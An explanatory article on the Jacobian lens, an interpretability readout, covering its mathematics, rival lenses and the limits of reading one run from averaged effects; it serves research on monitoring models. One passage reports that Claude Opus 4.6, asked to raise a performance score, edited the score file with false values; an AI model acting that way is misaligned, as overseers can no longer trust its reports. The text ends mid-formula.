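# What the average effect of internal directions on output shows about a language model's reasoning

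## What is a causal-influence readout, and what has been claimed for it?

A causal-influence readout describes a language model's internal state by the words that state tends to make the model produce. It is a tool of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks behave by studying the numbers inside them. The best-known example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). When applied to a model partway through its computation, the lens produces a ranked list of words. Anthropic treats these lists as evidence of what its model Claude is reasoning about but not writing down. If correct, this would be valuable, because people who check a model for dangerous behaviour can usually read only its text. How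 well the lists support this use depends on how researchers compute them and on several steps of argument from the lists to that conclusion.

### One prompt, from text to answer

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude, like other large language models, is a transformer, a neural network that processes text through a stack of similar stages called layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that initially encodes little more than which token it is.

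The list at each text position then passes through the layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes information within a position. Both blocks add their results to the list rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running list, usually several thousand numbers long, the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the Hugging Face site, compares it to a memory or communication channel that every block can read from and write to. The residual stream's value at one layer and one text position is called an activation.

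After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a score for its token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For the prompt about webs, Claude's most probable next token is "8".

The word "spider" occurs neither in the prompt nor in the answer. Interpretability researchers call this a two-hop prompt because a person would answer it in two steps, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Layers pass information to later layers only through the residual stream. If the model uses the same two steps, the residual stream must therefore contain a representation of "spider" after the layers that identify the animal and before the layers that retrieve the number of legs. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability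 team at Google DeepMind, gives this argument in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* and adds that the intermediate result is most likely a direction.

A direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as an activation, and an activation can point along it more or less strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the model processes text about cats. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives a simple score for how strongly a new activation points that way. The activation [0.4, 0.9, 0.2] scores 0.39, while [0, 0.9, 0] scores 0, although its middle neuron is just as active.

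Researchers prefer directions to single neurons because a concept is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. But neurons and layers are already parts of the network, whereas researchers have to search for directions. How they search matters because the directions they find may not be faithful to the original model, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field.

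### Correlating, changing, describing

To test whether an activation in the middle of the network has anything to do with spiders, a researcher can collect activations from many prompts that imply a spider and many that imply some other animal, then fit a direction or a classifier that tells the two groups apart. This is called a probe. A successful probe shows little more than that the property can be decoded from that layer. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal as an example. Activations at some layer may predict whether a model will refuse a request even if that layer contributes nothing to the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. Probes were most popular in the late 2010s, when language models had become too large to inspect neuron by neuron. Mueller and colleagues attribute the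 later move towards causal methods partly to the discovery that a probe can pick up a spurious property that merely accompanies the one of interest.

An intervention deals with this by changing the activation. The researcher runs the model on the prompt, overwrites part of an activation, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. Mueller and colleagues call the size of the change the indirect effect. It is the difference between some measure of the output, such as the logit of "8", when the activation has its natural value and the same measure when the activation has a value the experimenter chose. Which components appear important depends on whether the experimenter sets the activation to zero, adds noise to it, or replaces it with one from another prompt.

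Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's public summary of its paper, uses the example of a scoreboard to explain what interventions add. A scoreboard follows a game without affecting it, so altering the display would not change the game. If altering an activation changes the model's answer, the activation is more than a display. According to Joshi and colleagues, such a result shows only that this intervention changes this behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism behind the behaviour, or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt.

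A causal-influence readout describes an activation by its typical effect on the output. At the last layer, the logits follow directly from the unembedding, which has a row for every token. In the middle of the network, the remaining layers will transform the activation in ways that depend on the rest of the text. The J-lens replaces those layers with an average of their effect. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a very small change to an activation would shift the final residual stream, at the same text position and at later ones, and averaged the result over positions and over a thousand prompts. Combined with the unembedding, this average gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer, called the token's J-lens vector. To read a new activation, one scores it against all these vectors and sorts the tokens by score.

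*J-Space* applies the readout to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" enters the top of the list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24. At layer 25 the list shifts towards anatomy, with "legs" and "claws". "Spiders" would be an odd next word after "has", so the readout is doing something other than predicting the next token. The logit lens, an older readout that applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, does not show "spider" on this prompt until after layer 26.

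The readout is easy to misjudge because it resembles both an intervention and a probe. Like an intervention, it is based on causal effects. Nanda contrasts it with a linear regression from middle layers to the final one. The regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain given that the model is processing the concept of basketball, so it includes everything that usually goes with basketball. The Jacobian measures only what would become more likely in the output if the activation contained very slightly more of that concept. But like a probe, the readout doesn't change the run under study. The lens multiplies an activation by a matrix computed beforehand from other texts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, therefore takes the top tokens to describe what an activation disposes the model to say across contexts, rather than what the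 model happens to say in one context. *J-Space* states that only an intervention can establish what a direction does in a particular prompt.

Joshi and colleagues describe this gap using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have changed the other in this particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. A probe belongs on the lowest rung. The J-lens belongs on the middle rung because it averages over many small hypothetical changes. But much of what people want from it, such as "the model is now thinking of a spider", concerns a particular case and so belongs on the top rung.

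### The claim of July 2026

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that J-lens vectors should have some connection with what a model says, because of how they constructed them. Their main claim is that these directions, though found solely by their effect on what the model says, also carry reasoning that it never puts into words. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by combining non-negative amounts of a few J-lens vectors, and they report that it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. Even so, it seems to be disproportionately important in certain tasks. The model can report the J-space's contents, partly control them on instruction, use them for intermediate steps, and put the same content to many different uses, while fluent writing and simple recall go on largely without them. In the prompt about webs, swapping the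 "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Anthropic's public summary uses plainer and stronger words. It says that the J-space "uncovers Claude's internal thoughts" and that with the lens "we can read some of these hidden thoughts directly". Outside experts have used similar language. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes the statement that the J-space contains "covert thoughts". The word "thought" is disputed, and some later users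 of the method do without it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same lens to characterize "what a direction disposes the model to say", which is close to a definition of what the lens measures.

Nanda's review separates four claims in the paper. The scientific claim is that models have some internal space in which they store intermediate results, and the methodological claim is that the J-lens gives access to that space. The practical claim is that auditors can use the lens, and the philosophical claim is that the space resembles a global workspace. Nanda finds the scientific claim convincing and reports having replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful for generating hypotheses, with many false positives and some important omissions, and offers no strong opinion on the philosophical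 claim. A reader can therefore accept that models store intermediate results and still doubt that a particular word in a readout names one.

The method has spread quickly. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which mostly discards groups of activations that would make the average noisy. The J++ lens is also a single fixed matrix per layer, so the same questions about what an average effect can show apply to it.

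### Five inferences

*J-Space* notes that the list for the spider prompt looks convincing because the reader already knows what should be on it. Readouts are harder to judge in audits. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens readout. Anthropic presents this as the lens revealing the model's intentions. Inferring the intention from the word takes at least five steps, each of which could fail even if the earlier ones hold.

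The lens measures an average effect. Across a large sample of texts, slightly strengthening a certain direction tends to make the word "manipulation" more likely, either immediately or later in the text. We can only infer that the direction has this effect in the run under study, because that run has its own context. If the effect varies widely between texts, the average may describe hardly any of them.

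Even if the effect is real in this run, the direction may play no part in the reasoning. An activation can raise the probability of "spider" because the word might be needed a sentence later, while the number of legs comes from elsewhere in the network. Or the spider direction may overlap with the direction for "8", so that a swap changes the answer without any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues raised this second possibility and ran a further experiment to rule it out.

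Showing that a model uses a direction in its reasoning also doesn't establish the direction's meaning, which philosophers understand as what it is about, as distinct from what it causes. The lens can only label each direction with a single vocabulary token. A direction that later layers use to retrieve a number of legs might stand for spiders, arachnids in general, or animals that spin webs, and any of these could promote the word "spider". Joshi and colleagues compare this to first meeting speakers of an unknown language, when an expression that seems to mean "cold" may refer to the temperature, to discomfort, or to something metaphorical.

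Something can have a meaning without being a thought, as a dictionary entry does. On most accounts, to think that the animal is a spider is to combine two concepts in a definite way and take the result as true, and a ranked list of words shows neither. On combination, Gurnee and colleagues concede that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves open how the model binds them together. In the audit, a list containing "manipulation" would look the same whether the model intended to manipulate, assessed the edit as manipulative, or only represented the topic.

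All of this assumes that there is a fact about which steps the model goes through. We can be sure of the model's outputs and the numbers it computes along the way, but "it works out that the animal is a spider and then looks up the legs" is a description of those numbers, and other descriptions may fit them just as well. Joshi and colleagues hold that experiments can rule out some explanations, but that we cannot use the available evidence to identify a single true one among the rest. A more radical sceptic would deny that there is anything to find beyond the mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, "spider" is a convenient label for part of a calculation, and there is no answer to whether the model really reached eight by way of spiders.

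## How is a direction computed from its average effect on output?

The J-lens computes its directions by averaging the effects of very small changes to activations. The calculation requires little more than calculus, but it involves several choices that affect what a word in the readout can be evidence of.

### From a nudge to a matrix

Consider one text, one layer $\ell$ and one text position $t$. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation there, a list of $d$ numbers, and let $h_{L,t'}$ be the residual stream after the last layer $L$ at some position $t'$. Now add a small list of numbers $\delta$ to $h_{\ell,t}$ and let the remaining layers run. Information in these models only flows forward through the text, so this nudge can change the last layer at position $t$ and at later positions, but not at earlier ones. If the nudge is small enough, the change is proportional to it:

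$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, a $d \times d$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number at the last layer changes as the $j$th number at layer $\ell$ changes. The matrix gives a first-order approximation, which treats the response as a straight line.

A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and the particular use that this text makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged:

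$$J_\ell \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The index $x$ runs over a thousand 128-token texts that resemble the model's training data, $t$ runs over the positions in each text, and $t'$ runs over $t$ and all later positions.

Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they need it. In Nanda's example, when a model reaches Michael Jordan's name in a sentence, it retrieves that he played basketball, along with other facts such as his connection to Chicago, before the text shows which ones are relevant. "Basketball" is a poor guess for the next word but a reasonable one for a later word.

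Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that $J_\ell$ gives the exact average first-order effect of adding the same nudge in every text, even if the Jacobians of individual texts differ widely. But as Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to track your tangent space*, real activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones, and the average also reflects how the network responds to unrealistic nudges that lead out of that part.

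In practice, researchers find these effects with backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, instead of applying the nudges one at a time. Backpropagation starts from one number at the last layer and computes how sensitive it is to every activation in earlier layers, so covering all $d$ numbers takes $d$ backward passes per text. Researchers have to do this only once per model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note two details of the reference code that the formula doesn't show. The code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each text, where activations have unusual statistics. Summing makes little difference. If the average gives every pair of positions the same weight, the sum is a constant multiple of it, and the normalization described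 below removes the constant. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

To read an activation $h$, one replaces all the remaining layers with $J_\ell$ and then carries out the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h) \;=\; \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

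Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, and $\text{norm}$ is the final normalization, which divides the list by a measure of its overall size and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain learned in training.

Dividing by the overall size affects all tokens alike, and softmax preserves their order. Murphy and Brostow absorb the gains into the unembedding and write $u_w$ for the adjusted row that belongs to token $w$. For a common type of normalization called RMSNorm, the ranking then depends only on the scores

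$$v_w^\top h, \qquad \text{where}\quad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

The token's J-lens vector is $v_w$. The $\top$ in $J_\ell^\top$ swaps the matrix's rows and columns, and $v_w^\top h$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $v_w$ and $h$. Among all small changes to $h$ of a given size, one along $v_w$ raises the token's score the most on average.

However, the readout goes beyond this result. $J_\ell$ describes the effect of very small changes, but the readout multiplies it by the whole activation, as if the remaining layers responded linearly all the way from zero. The derivation does not guarantee that they do, so whether the resulting list is informative has to be tested empirically.

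### Two coordinates and two tokens

Imagine a model whose residual stream contains only two numbers and whose vocabulary contains only "spider" and "eight". Each text has one position, and the two numbers at the last layer are the logits.

In context A, increasing the first number at layer $\ell$ by 1 raises the logit of "spider" by 1 and that of "eight" by 2. Context A might be a question about how many legs an animal has. In context B, the same increase raises "spider" by 1 but lowers "eight" by 2, perhaps because the text has just given the number and is unlikely to repeat it. Increasing the second number by 1 raises "eight" by 1 in both contexts and leaves "spider" alone. With "spider" in the top row and "eight" in the bottom row, the two Jacobians and their average are

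$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_\ell=\tfrac12(A+B)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first number's effect on "spider" survives the averaging because it is the same in both contexts. Its effects on "eight" cancel.

Multiplying the activation $(3, 1)$ by $J_\ell$ gives a score of 3 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so "spider" ranks first. Normalization (with gains of 1) divides both scores by $\sqrt5$, their root mean square, and softmax turns the results into probabilities of about 71% and 29%. The Jacobian of context A alone would give scores of 3 and 7, and that of context B would give 3 and −5, so the averaged score for "spider" matches its score in both contexts, but the averaged score for "eight" doesn't match its score in either.

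The J-lens vectors are the rows of $J_\ell$, so "spider" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "eight" has $(0, 1)$.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

A real vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has numbers. If we could add and subtract J-lens vectors in any amounts, we could usually build every possible activation, and in many different ways. We would then learn nothing about an activation from knowing that it is a combination of J-lens vectors.

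This is why the J-space admits only non-negative amounts of a few vectors. Gurnee and colleagues usually set the maximum number, $k$, to 25 or less, because they found that only about 25 vectors are meaningfully active at a time. In symbols, the J-space is

$$\Big\{\,\sum_{w\in S} a_w v_w \;:\; S \text{ contains at most } k \text{ tokens, and every } a_w\ge 0\Big\}$$

The J-space is not a linear subspace. A linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member, including negative ones. With $k=1$ in the two-token model, the J-space consists of two half-lines, along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It contains $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but not their sum $(3,1)$ or the negative multiple $(-3,0)$. In a real model, the J-space consists of many overlapping cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens. Adding two activations that use 25 vectors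 each can produce one that needs 50.

Few activations lie exactly in the J-space, so the researchers look for the nearest point in it. The gradient pursuit algorithm searches for a few vectors and non-negative amounts that together approximate the activation well. The result is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. For $(3,1)$ with $k=1$, these are $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The words this procedure selects can differ from those at the top of the ranked list. The vectors for "spider" and "spiders" presumably point in similar directions, so both would score highly on the same activation, but adding the second to a sparse combination that already contains the first would improve the approximation little.

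The name has caused some confusion, and usage varies. Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" for the geometry of the J-lens vectors themselves. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use the same vectors to build an actual subspace. They collect words that express doubt or certainty, sort them into four kinds of uncertainty, and subtract the average certainty vector from the average doubt vector for each kind. All combinations of the four resulting directions, with positive or negative amounts, form a four-dimensional subspace. Researchers can use such a subspace to measure how strongly an activation points towards doubt, but it covers only the topic they chose in advance.

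### Changing an activation with J-lens vectors

Researchers also use J-lens vectors to alter activations while the model runs. The simplest method is steering, which adds a multiple of a token's vector:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h+\alpha\, v_w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the token. Ablation removes exactly as much of the vector as the activation contains, so that the token's score becomes zero:

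$$h \;\leftarrow\; h-\frac{v_w^\top h}{\lVert v_w\rVert^2}\,v_w$$

Here $\lVert v_w\rVert$ is the length of the vector.

A swap exchanges one token for another. Call the tokens $s$ and $t$, and let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are $v_s$ and $v_t$. The swap first finds how much of each vector the activation contains, then exchanges the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{swapped}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

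$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives how much of each of the two vectors to combine to get as close as possible to $h$. The list $c$ holds these two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes also multiply the swapped amounts by a constant. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

Adding the token "ant" to the two-coordinate model, with the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, shows why the formula needs the pseudoinverse. This vector overlaps with the "spider" vector $(1,0)$, as expected for two small animals. The activation $(3,1)$ scores 3 for "spider" and 2.6 for "ant", but much of the "ant" score comes from the overlap. The activation equals 2.25 times the "spider" vector plus 1.25 times the "ant" vector. Swapping these amounts gives the activation $(2.6, 1.8)$, which scores 2.6 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The scores swap exactly here because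 the two vectors have the same length.

Ablation does not make this correction. Removing "ant" from $(3,1)$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, which unintentionally lowers the "spider" score from 3 to 1.44. In a real model with tens of thousands of overlapping vectors, removing one word will usually weaken others.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the J-lens with $J_\ell$ replaced by the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged. This amounts to assuming that the model stores a concept in the same direction at every layer. In the two-coordinate model, the average happens to be the identity, so the two lenses agree. In real models, they agree in the last few layers, where little computation remains, and differ in earlier layers. The assumption can fail badly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues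 (2023) found that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model.

The tuned lens, an alternative to the logit lens, learns a correction for each layer. The correction is a matrix and a bias (a constant list of numbers), both trained to make the readout match the model's actual next-token probabilities as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output from an early layer, but less good at showing the steps in between. On a prompt where the model has to identify the planet Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the way through it shows only fragments of words.

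Gurnee and colleagues chose that prompt to show how the other lenses fail, so their larger comparison is better evidence. They used six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a concept as found if it was among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and for passages that hint at an unnamed concept, and substantial for foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst and found almost nothing on two of the sets.

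On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network the J-lens was worse at this than even the logit lens.

The comparison with the tuned lens is a little one-sided, since its designers built it to predict outputs. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the layers, its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every activation. The comparison with the logit lens matters more, because the logit lens requires no averaging and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, captures much of the same structure. The Jacobian is therefore only partly responsible for making intermediate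 concepts readable as words.

### Derivatives and regressions

A Jacobian can show "Mars" where a fitted map skips to "red". Nanda's explanation is that the Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to an activation, which is too small to set off further computation. If the activation contains slightly more of a concept, the later layers pass the difference on but don't compute what follows from it.

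Suppose $x$ is the amount of "Mars" in an activation, which is 1 in texts that involve Mars and 0 in all others. The later layers copy $x$ to the output and also add one unit of "red" whenever $x$ is greater than 0.5. A regression across the two kinds of text gives both "Mars" and "red" a slope of 1, because both go from 0 to 1 as $x$ does. A nudge from 0 to 0.01, or from 1 to 1.01, raises "Mars" by 0.01 but doesn't change "red", because $x$ doesn't cross the threshold. The average Jacobian therefore has a slope of 1 for "Mars" and 0 for "red".

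The explanation works only if the later layers act like a switch. If "red" increased gradually with $x$, even a small increase in $x$ would raise it, and the J-lens would also list the answer.

It depends on something else as well, which emerges from a theorem in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, published in August 2026. Its authors, Yan, Ding and colleagues, write $f(h)$ for the average of the last layer's states at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the activation $h$. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve familiar from statistics, then

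$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] \;=\; \text{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian. The right side is the slope from a least-squares linear regression of $f(h)$ on $h$. $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)$ measures how the output and the activation vary together, and $\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$ corrects for how much the activation itself varies.

The proof uses integration by parts, which turns the average slope of a function into a correlation between its values and the rate at which the probability of an activation falls off. In a Gaussian distribution, that rate is proportional to the distance from the mean, so the average slope can be computed from the covariance between activation and output, as in a regression.

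So with Gaussian activations, an averaged Jacobian would equal the regression slope. In the Mars example, a Gaussian $x$ would sometimes fall right next to the threshold, where a tiny change switches "red" on. These cases would be rare, but their effects would be large enough to bring the average back to the regression slope. Nanda's explanation therefore works only if activations mostly stay away from such thresholds, as they do when a concept is either clearly present or clearly absent. The J-lens and the tuned lens might also differ for other reasons, since the tuned lens includes a bias and predicts only the next token.

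Yan and colleagues conclude that the J-lens approximates the best linear readout. It has errors because no straight line can reproduce a curved response and because real activations are not exactly Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, both errors shrink towards the last layer, which would explain why J-lens readouts are poor in early layers.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian argument. They object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues use the same theorem to motivate one of their extensions, but they also warn that its assumptions don't hold exactly and that the output depends on more than the one activation.

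Ostrow and colleagues instead work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert \;=\; a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect in individual cases. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In the two-coordinate model, nudging the first number changes the logits by $(1,2)$ in context A and by $(1,-2)$ in context B. Each effect has length about 2.24, but their average, $(1,0)$, has length 1, so $\rho_c$ is about 0.45.

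This account requires no assumption about how activations are distributed. It also shows that the J-lens is biased towards information with a steady effect, such as a document's topic, over information whose effect changes from word to word, such as grammatical category. The lens could miss a concept that the model uses differently in every context, even if the concept is crucial each time.

### How much the recipe matters

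Gurnee and colleagues tried replacing the mean with the median, holding the model's attention patterns fixed, and counting only effects at the current position or only those at later ones. They report fairly consistent results, though holding attention fixed sometimes made the directions more effective in ablations. The number of texts made little difference. With ten texts, the J-lens already beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and using a thousand improved it only modestly. Nanda's team used 25 texts in its replication.

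Nanda interprets one of these tests differently. He thinks most of the improvement over the logit lens comes from including later positions, because versions of the lens that count only the present position did just slightly better than the logit lens. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B support this view, at least for two-hop questions. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words. Using only present-position effects reduced this count by about 9% on average over six tasks, and by about 20% on two-hop questions.

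Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians being averaged. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to the next few tokens, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, which suggests that many of the discarded pairs add noise. But on two-hop questions, the kind most often cited as evidence of hidden reasoning, the same filter made almost no difference (16.4 compared with 16.6).

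More recent versions change how the derivatives are calculated. The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues describe in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), keeps the model's normal computation but changes the rules for working backwards through it. It treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant, does the same for part of each neuron's response curve, and splits the credit evenly where a layer multiplies two signals together. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" at the name "Jordan" from layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. It revealed more intermediate concepts than the J-lens in all but the smallest models tested, and the gap widened with model size. On 30 two-hop questions, ablating R-lens directions also reduced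 accuracy more than ablating J-lens directions in nearly every model.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that R-lens vectors still apply to the same activations and vocabulary as J-lens vectors. But with the backward rules changed, the matrix no longer gives the true average effect of a small nudge. Readouts improved even though the calculation moved away from the average effect that was supposed to justify them, so measuring that effect accurately may not be what makes a direction informative.

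According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the J++ lens also changes the backward rules and gives each of its eight groups of activations a weight in the average. Researchers fit these weights on questions with known intermediate answers, choosing weights that make those answers appear in the readout. This is a sensible way to build a better tool, but it makes the lens partly a probe. A J++ readout that shows the hidden step of a similar question is therefore weaker evidence for the original claim that effects on output are enough to find such steps.

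## What does an average effect say about a single run?

The score for "fake" in a J-lens readout combines a J-lens vector, computed from a thousand texts unrelated to the run under study, with an activation from that run. A high score is evidence that a certain direction tends to make the model say "fake" across many texts, and that the current activation points strongly along it. The score doesn't measure whether the direction is affecting the model's output in this run, because the calculation replaces the later layers' response in this run with their average response in other texts.

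Descriptions of the lens often don't distinguish these claims. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the score measures "how strongly the current activation will promote the corresponding token". The word "will" presents an average effect as a prediction about the current run. Gurnee and colleagues more carefully describe the list as the words that an activation is disposed to make the model say, on average across contexts.

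### How an average can mislead

Take a hundred contexts and measure how much one unit of some direction adds to the logit of "fake" in each. Suppose it adds 5 in 20 contexts and nothing in the other 80. The average effect is

$$\frac{20\times 5+80\times 0}{100}=1$$

An activation with three units of this direction gets a score of 3 from it in every context. If the effect is proportional to the amount, the direction adds 15 to the logit in 20 of the 100 contexts and nothing in the other 80, so the score is wrong in all of them. For someone who sees "fake" in a readout and knows nothing else about the context, there is a one in five chance that the direction has any effect.

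Now suppose the direction adds 4 to the logit for "fake" in half the contexts and subtracts 4 in the other half. Its average effect is 0, so it contributes nothing to the lens's score for "fake" in any context, even though it changes the logit every time.

The context coherence that Ostrow and colleagues define, $\rho_c$, detects only one of these problems. For a single logit, it is the size of the average effect divided by the average size of the effects:

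| Effect of one unit on the logit of "fake" | Average | Context coherence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in all 100 contexts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +5 in 20 contexts, 0 in 80 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +4 in 50 contexts, −4 in 50 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The direction whose effects cancel has a coherence of 0. But the direction that works in only 20 contexts has the maximum coherence of 1, as does the one that works in all of them, because its effects never conflict. The standard deviation would distinguish these last two, but the lens matrix stores only the average.

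Real Jacobians vary a lot from text to text. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 of them for each of four open models, using 96 texts that included recipes, contracts, computer code and encyclopedia articles in six languages. They compared how strongly each matrix amplifies the directions it amplifies most, and the average matrix differed clearly from the individual ones. This can happen even if all the individual matrices are equally strong. If the network amplifies a few directions in each text, but different ones each time, the average matrix amplifies many directions weakly.

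Gurnee and colleagues also report that the Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, so a few very large ones can dominate the mean. They got similar results with the median, which is somewhat reassuring because a direction that has an effect in only 20 of 100 texts has a median effect of zero. However, they averaged over the positions within each text before taking the median across texts, so a direction that has an effect at only one in five positions in each text would still have a nonzero median.

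Effects may cancel completely less often than they could in theory. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a marker in the previous token reverses the meaning of the current one. When the marker reversed the meaning half the time, an ideal predictor's effects would have cancelled exactly, giving a coherence of 0. The transformers' effects were much more consistent, which suggests training may favour directions that work the same way in every context.

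But a direction can also make the word it represents less likely. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. When they ablated the "France" vector in layers between 38% and 54% of the way through the network, Claude could still name France about as well as before. But across 63 such items, it became roughly five times as likely to give the implied answer when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change along the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. So in these layers, the "France" direction seems to help Claude avoid saying "France" when the task requires it. In later layers, ablating it made "France" less likely under both instructions.

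### Patients and models

Statisticians face the same problem in medicine. The effect of a drug on one patient is the difference between what happens if the patient takes it and what happens if the same patient doesn't. A clinical trial estimates the average of these differences, called the average treatment effect. If a drug adds five years of life for a fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is one year, the same as if every patient gained one year. Comparing groups, such as younger and older patients, may reveal some of the variation, but the result for each group is still an average.

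The trial can't measure individual effects directly because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Giving it to the untreated patients a year later doesn't solve this, because they have changed in the meantime. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

It hardly arises for language models, because a researcher can intervene and rerun the remaining layers from exactly the same state. For a text $x$ and a token $w$, the individual effect of a direction is

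$$\tau_w(x)=z_w(h)-z_w(h')$$

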